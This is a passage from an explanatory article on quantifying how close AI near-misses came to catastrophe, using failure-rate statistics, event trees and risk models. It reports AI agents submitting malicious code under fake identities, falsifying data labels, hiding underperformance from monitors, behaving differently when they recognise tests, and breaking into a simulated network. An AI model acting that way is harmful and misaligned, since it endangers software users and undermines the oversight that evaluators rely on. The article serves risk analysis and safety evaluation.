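A monitor can also detect an attack without stopping it. OpenAI's working monitor ranks its alerts and pages the security team for those with the top priority. In one set of staged sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes avoided a top-priority ranking. A flag that someone reads the next morning may count as a detection in the test but come too late in a real incident, as AISI's July alert did for the project maintainer. Detection rates are therefore an upper limit on how often a monitor works as a safeguard.

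### What a clean record is worth

Some of these tests recorded no failures at all. To see how much that proves, suppose that a safeguard fails with probability p on each demand, independently. The chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3**

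For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives **p ≈ 3/n**. After 300 demands without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so after one failure in 300 demands, the rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

The Bayesian calculation gives a best estimate as well as a limit. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, n successes and no failures give a Beta(1, n + 1) posterior distribution, whose mean, 1/(n + 2), is the best estimate.

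| Clean demands | 95% upper limit | Mean with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.005% |

Most near-misses leave the analyst in the top row of the table. If a safeguard has held once and the analyst knew nothing about it beforehand, its expected failure probability is still one in three. Staged demands can move it down the table within days. If two safeguards have each passed 300 staged demands and they fail independently, the rate at which both fail could be about 1 in 10,000. Showing the same by testing the pair together would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

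The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had Astra label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, so the 95% limit is 0.015%. With only that explanation removed, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), about 11 times the limit. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

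### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently, so tests can overstate or understate how often it misbehaves. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model.

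If Astra behaved well whenever it recognised a test, and always said so in its reasoning, the estimates would need only a modest correction. At a recognition rate of 50.6%, only about half the runs would be informative, so a rate of 0.17% would become 0.34% and the upper limit from 20,000 clean runs would become 0.03%. The greater difficulty is that there is no count of the runs in which Astra recognises a test without writing it down.

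OpenAI partly checked whether test awareness affected the results of its coding simulation. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned it, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also showed a model the real and simulated records of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

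Recognising AISI's simulation may have made Astra misbehave more, because an agent could reason that attacking an invented project hurts nobody, and Astra sometimes gave that justification. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the target was fake, the 29.2% figure would be a poor guide to real use. Souly and colleagues report some evidence against this possibility. Astra attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the flaws it claimed to have found in the simulation did not exist. In one case it called a file's fingerprint fake for having 63 characters, when it had 64.

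The earlier, less realistic version of the test had attacks in 12% of runs, compared with 29.2% in the later version. If disbelief in the scenario were the main cause, the less realistic version should have had more attacks, though the versions may have differed in other ways. AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the rise from Sol to Astra to simulation awareness or rule it out.

### Conditions that differ from use

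Disabling a safeguard lets testers measure the model more cleanly but gives them no evidence about the safeguard. Estimating the released product's rate from AISI's 29.2% would require knowing how often OpenAI's classifiers miss this behaviour. If they missed one attack in 100, about 0.3% of such runs would still go wrong. The 29.2% figure is more relevant to a laboratory that runs hacking tests with the classifiers off, as AISI did in July.

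The tasks are also unusual by design, because AISI generated scenarios likely to produce the behaviour. How often it occurs in real use depends on how often users' tasks resemble those scenarios. If one task in 10,000 does, OpenAI's 54,218 coding tasks would include on average about five such situations and one or two attacks, with a one-in-five chance of no attacks. A representative sample can therefore miss a dangerous situation that a targeted test finds easily, but the targeted test can't show how common the situation is. An estimate for deployment needs both, along with usage logs that show how often the situation arises.

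Tests of safeguards can leave out the most important one. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with far stronger protection than its earlier cyber ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the network's research section in every completed run. But the network had no security staff to respond, AISI had turned off some of its protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team. The test gives a failure rate for one network's automatic defences, but not for the security staff who would normally back them up.

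### When the next model arrives

GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over Zero Energy on every attempt. Tests against Sol alone would have recorded no network failures in n demands, and the 3/n rule would have put a low upper limit on the network's failure rate. With the next model, the network failed every time. OpenAI's reasoning-only monitor got worse almost as abruptly. It caught nearly all of Sol's hidden underperformance on the knowledge test but less than 11% of Astra's.

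The tests go out of date quickly. AISI published its supply-chain results on 28 September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale about seven weeks later, by mid-November, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version on Zero Energy and that the released version had tighter safeguards, so even the most recent result did not come from the version customers were using.

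Results for an old model are still useful as a prior for the new one if the prior is wide enough. Between Sol and Astra, the rate of supply-chain attacks in AISI's tests rose nearly fivefold, while the rate of falsified labels fell about 200-fold. To cover both changes, a prior based on Sol would have had to allow for a newer model being less safe in some respects and for rates changing by much more than tenfold.

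Tests also become less useful over time, which limits the value of rerunning old ones on each new model. Astra's reasoning differed enough from that of earlier models that AISI's tools sometimes missed its remarks about being in a simulation. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for several months, but the Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them.

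## Estimating how close an AI near-miss came

An incident report shows which safeguards an event got past, and controlled tests give failure rates for a few safeguards under stated conditions. To estimate how close an AI near-miss came to catastrophe, an analyst has to combine the two and fill the gaps with judgement. The procedure below adapts the NRC's. Reactor analysts take failure rates from decades of equipment records, whereas this procedure uses ranges.

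1. State the end state in terms that a third party could check: the kind of harm, its scale and a deadline.
2. Draw the event tree forward from the point that the event had reached.
3. Treat every safeguard that failed or was absent as certain to fail. Give a safeguard that held its ordinary chance of failing, as the NRC does.
4. Give each remaining step a range of probabilities, assuming that the earlier steps have already gone wrong.
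5. Look for causes that could defeat several of those steps at once, and allow for them.
6. Report the result as a range, and list the inputs.
7. Report separately how often the initiating event happens, with the exposure.

### The refused code

In July 2026 an agent that AISI was testing submitted malicious code to an open-source project, and the maintainer refused it. All the probabilities in this example are round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic, and neither AISI nor anyone else has estimated them.

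The end state here is more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, caused by the code within 90 days. The 90-day deadline is invented. The two thresholds come from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it, and an outsider could check whether either had been crossed.

The tree starts with the code in front of the maintainer, and four things would still have had to go wrong from there. It includes no credit for safeguards missing from AISI's test.

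| Remaining step | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| The maintainer accepts the code | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Other contributors and automated scans miss it before release | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| It runs on important systems and gets past their defences | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| The damage reaches the end state before anyone contains it | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| All four | 5×10⁻⁸ to 7.5×10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying the four low ends gives a conditional catastrophe probability of 1 in 20 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about 1 in 1,300.

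The maintainer's range of 10% to 50% already depends a good deal on judgement. With no prior knowledge of maintainers, one refusal would give a 90% interval of 3% to 78%. The narrower range assumes that maintainers are usually careful but that an agent with several fake identities can sometimes wear one down.

AISI's security alert belongs in the containment step. It came on 28 July, at most three days after the submission. If the maintainer had accepted the code, AISI's staff would probably have found out when they reviewed the runs, and could have warned the project. The same submission from an operator that did not monitor its agents should get higher numbers in that row.

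The probability is much higher for a milder end state. The chance that the code would have reached the project's users is the product of the first two rows, between 1 in 200 and about 1 in 7.

The tree covers only one path. The agent also tried to get people to run malicious code directly, and a full estimate would add the probability of that path and any others. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, similarly say that an AI risk model that covers only some of the possible scenarios may in effect give a lower bound.

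The frequency goes on a separate line so that a reader with better evidence for one line can replace it without redoing the other. If this was the only submission of its kind in AISI's 122 runs, the rate was 0.8% of runs (95% interval 0.02% to 4.5%), subject to all the reservations that apply to those runs.

### Which input drives the spread

The top of the range is 15,000 times the bottom. The next table shows the ratio that would remain if research determined one of the four inputs exactly.

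| Input known exactly | Top of the range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|
| None | 15,000 |
| Maintainer | 3,000 |
| Other contributors and scans | 2,500 |
| Defences of important systems | 1,500 |
| Containment | 300 |

Containment matters most because its range spans a factor of 50. The incident also provides less evidence about containment than about any other input, because the code never got that far. Tests on maintainers who had agreed to take part could narrow the range in the top row with fairly little effort, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

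The two ends of the range assume that the analyst is wrong in the same direction on all four inputs. Risk analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation instead, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If each input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results lie between about 0.5 and 70 in a million. The median is 6 in a million. The mean is higher, at 17 in a million, because a few high results pull it up.

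The simulation cut the spread from 15,000-fold to about 130-fold without any new evidence, by assuming that errors in the four inputs are unrelated. Under that assumption, a guess that is too high is usually offset by one that is too low. But an assessor who trusts maintainers too much may well trust scans and containment too much as well. If all four errors moved together, the 90% interval would run from 8 in 100 million to 5 in 10,000, and the mean would be 78 in a million.

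### When the steps fail together

Apart from linked errors in the estimates, the failures themselves may be linked. Code disguised well enough to fool the maintainer is more likely than average to fool the next reader and the scanner. Jackson and colleagues write that AI risk models usually assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. They also point out that the number of pairs that could be linked grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten.

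A version of the reactor analysts' beta factor gives a rough idea of the effect. Let β be the share of the maintainer's failures whose cause also defeats both the other reviewers and the defences of important systems. The chance that all three fail is then

**maintainer × (β + (1 − β) × reviewers × defences)**

The table uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is 0.22 for the maintainer, 0.12 for the reviewers, 0.032 for the defences and 0.007 for containment.

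| Share of failures with a shared cause | Conditional catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 in a million |
| 2% | 38 in a million |
| 10% | 160 in a million |
| 20% | 320 in a million |

Even a β of 2% raises the result sixfold. Analysts use 2% to 20% for parallel parts of one reactor system, but nobody has measured β for code review. With that range, the conditional catastrophe probability runs from 2 in a million to 6 in 1,000. Ignoring shared causes had understated the low end by a factor of 40 and the high end by a factor of about 7.

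Shared causes also affect which remedy to choose. A second reviewer who reads the code the same way as the maintainer adds little protection against a good disguise. A different kind of check, such as whether a real person is behind an account, would add more because it could fail only for a different reason, and the agent's fake identities would have had to pass it.

### A test run with safeguards off

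The score for the refused code starts from something that happened. A laboratory may also want to know how much risk it took on by running tests with safeguards off, including in weeks when no agent misbehaved. Such a period is a degraded condition, and the NRC's ΔCDP calculation carries over:

**added probability = (initiating events per hour with safeguards off − with them on) × hours × conditional catastrophe probability**

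Suppose, with more invented numbers, that a laboratory runs 500 tests of four hours each in one week, or 2,000 agent-hours. With safeguards off, agents send malicious code to outsiders 0.5 times per 1,000 agent-hours. With them on, the rate is 0.005. The added probability, taking the median of 6 in a million for each submission and leaving out shared causes, is

**(0.0005 − 0.000005) × 2,000 × 6×10⁻⁶ ≈ 6×10⁻⁶**

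The week gets the same score as the refused code, although the laboratory had a 37% chance of seeing no submission. If the laboratory continued at that pace for a year, the added probability would be about 1 in 3,200.

Under the NRC's rule, the exposure time began when AISI first gave open internet access to a model capable of misusing it. AISI's audit of past evaluations may show when that was.

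The rate of initiating events has to come from a source other than the incident. If the analyst takes one submission in 122 runs as the rate and the same 122 runs as the exposure, their product is one submission, and the formula returns the event's own score. Staged tests or other laboratories' records could supply an independent rate. An analyst who scores both the event and the condition should report the higher result, as the NRC does.

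### Where better inputs could come from

Published work on AI risk models offers methods for estimating such ranges, but so far few numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of established risk analysis on the most capable AI systems as comparatively limited.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods used for reactors and spacecraft. An analyst can calculate how often a power grid fails from the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but an AI model has no such parts and may fail in ways nobody has listed. Assessors therefore estimate a probability band, typically an order of magnitude wide, instead of a single value. They work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and write down their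 assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card. For the refused code, assessors could use this approach to record the four ranges and the reasons for them consistently, but they would still have to supply the values.

One source of values is *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting probability estimates from specialists. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applied it to one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, criminals have tricked their way into a large US company and now have to build and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, they asked what the chance would be if the criminals had an AI model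 that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole set. Only seven people answered every question in the two-hour online workshop, and the researchers excluded two for misreading what they were asked. The remaining experts disagreed along group lines. One group thought a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals of limited skill. The other thought solving puzzles proves little, because they are too tidy to resemble real malware development.

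A range of 40% to 65% is much narrower than any in the refused-code example. But the experts had a baseline, and nobody has one for containing malicious code written by an AI agent. The range also measures how much a handful of people disagreed, and they may all have been wrong by more than that.

The same organisation, SaferAI, then built a full method. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) separately estimate the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the resulting harm, first without AI and then with it. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. According to Jackson and colleagues, a companion paper found that AI increased the risk across types of attack, sometimes by making attackers more capable and sometimes by letting them attempt more.

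To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three. It also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts, because human experts can need up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. When the simulated experts judged the same AI models from two different benchmarks, their answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This suggests the method is consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

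Two features of the method are directly relevant to the refused code. Each round of the simulation takes all its inputs from one expert, so a pessimist's numbers stay together and errors cancel less than in the independent draws above. The authors also warn that if tests understate what an AI system can do, because testers did not try hard enough or the system hid its ability, every estimate built on those tests will be too low. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other input.

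Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split expected loss into the probability that a system fails, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. The second factor is close to the conditional catastrophe probability. It depends on how automated the system is, which they score by the worst of three things: who makes the decisions, how easily people can override them, and how quickly people detect failures. AISI's alert came after the code had reached the maintainer, so slow detection would have determined the score.

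They prove that the middle factor equals the probability that the system carries out a faulty output, if harm is certain once it does. They illustrate this with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty software placed orders automatically. The condition fits that case fairly well, because each bad order lost money as it went through. For the refused code, the condition would mean that catastrophe was certain once the maintainer accepted it, and the estimate would be 10% to 50%. No one has yet tested the framework empirically, and for AI agents it would need a longer chain between the faulty action and the harm.

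### A loss-of-control estimate with a narrow interval

A preprint from June 2026 applies the same kind of arithmetic to a much larger question, the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its median estimate is 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The preprint also cites an expert survey in which answers to a similar question ranged from 10% to 80%, so its interval appears to leave out nearly all of the disagreement among experts.

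The model has six threats, such as an AI that deceives its developers, and two or three preventive safeguards against each. It multiplies the probability of each threat by the failure probabilities of its safeguards and adds up the six results. For the deceptive AI, the central values give 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 2.7%.

The interval is narrow partly because the input ranges are narrow. For instance, the authors put the chance that a sandbox fails to contain a self-improving AI at 50% to 70%. They note that no source states this range directly, and they inferred it from general discussion of how often such containment fails. The published interval takes these ranges as given.

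The simulation then drew each of the 23 inputs independently, 1,000 times. High draws cancelled low ones, as they did for the refused code, and with 23 inputs far more of them cancelled. Setting every input to the bottom of its range gives 4.3%, and setting every input to the top gives 30%. In the paper's sensitivity test, moving only the six threat probabilities up or down together gave results from 8.2% to 17.9%, a range about three times as wide as the published interval. Splitting the threats into smaller pieces, each with its own independent range, would have narrowed the interval further.

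The model also assumes that safeguards fail independently, although the same ones appear on several paths. Techniques for aligning AI with human intentions, for example, guard against three of the six threats. If the other safeguards on each path always failed whenever the strongest did, the central values would give 38% instead of 12%. The paper acknowledges that linked failures could raise the risk, but describes the narrow interval as a sign of robustness. However, that interval depends on assuming that each of the 23 guesses is nearly right and that their errors are independent.

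### Whether such numbers mislead

That preprint illustrates what critics of numerical estimates worry about. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, write that precise quantification is not always feasible or appropriate, partly because the science of measuring AI is underdeveloped. They point to coarser scoring, such as the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that adding detail to a model can give a false sense of accuracy when there is little evidence to support it.

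The estimate depends on the number of steps, which is a weakness. Adding a fifth step to the refused-code tree, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, would lower the bottom of the estimate tenfold and halve the top, though nothing about the event would have changed. An assessor who wanted a reassuring answer could get one by listing more steps. To prevent this, the SaferAI method's rules exclude steps that are not necessary for the outcome and steps that fail in a way an earlier step already covers. These rules help only if someone other than the interested party checks the tree.

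Nobody can yet check the results against outcomes because, as Jackson and colleagues note, the catastrophes in question have not happened and near-misses are poorly documented. Reactor scores could at least be checked against Three Mile Island, but even that check could not rule out scores that were 40 times too high. Readers may also wrongly compare the results with reactor scores. A median of 6 in a million for the refused code is above the NRC's threshold for a precursor, but the NRC's figure refers to core damage and comes from a detailed model of a plant.

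Defenders of ranges reply that two models can disagree about the size of risks and still rank them in the same order. Jackson and colleagues make this argument about interventions, and it also works for incidents that share steps. One example is the malicious Python package from Mythos 5 that ran on 15 systems. No maintainer had to approve it and nobody caught it before release, so the first two steps are certain. With the same illustrative numbers for the remaining steps, its range is 1×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻³, which overlaps the range for the refused code. On these numbers, the package still came between 7 and 200 times closer to catastrophe, because the remaining steps are common to both incidents and cancel out. The ranking would fail if the package was much less likely than the project's code to reach important systems.

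A range can also show which factor to fix. AISI cannot make outside maintainers more careful, but it can cut the number of submissions that reach them. In its staged tests, one sentence about scope cut full attacks by GPT-6 Astra about sixfold. If that effect carried over, the risk from such tests would fall by the same factor whether the conditional catastrophe probability is 1 in 20 million or 1 in 1,300.

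Describing a near-miss in words requires the same judgements as estimating it in numbers. An assessor who calls an event "closely averted" has also decided how strong the remaining safeguards were, but readers can't tell which of the assessor's judgements they would dispute. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the records show none, something in the model is wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute.

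The reply is weaker for incidents that share no steps. The false report about the Chinese ship involved military checks and the restraint of two governments, so none of its uncertainty would cancel out when an analyst compared it with the refused code. The analyst could rank the two incidents only if their ranges barely overlapped.

The kind of estimate needed also depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a lower bound, or just knowing whether risk goes up or down, may be enough for choosing between safety measures, while enforcing a limit on risk may call for a conservative upper bound. AISI could use the refused-code estimate to decide which safeguard to restore first, but not to show that the test had been acceptably safe, because the top of the range is about 1 in 180 after allowing for shared causes.
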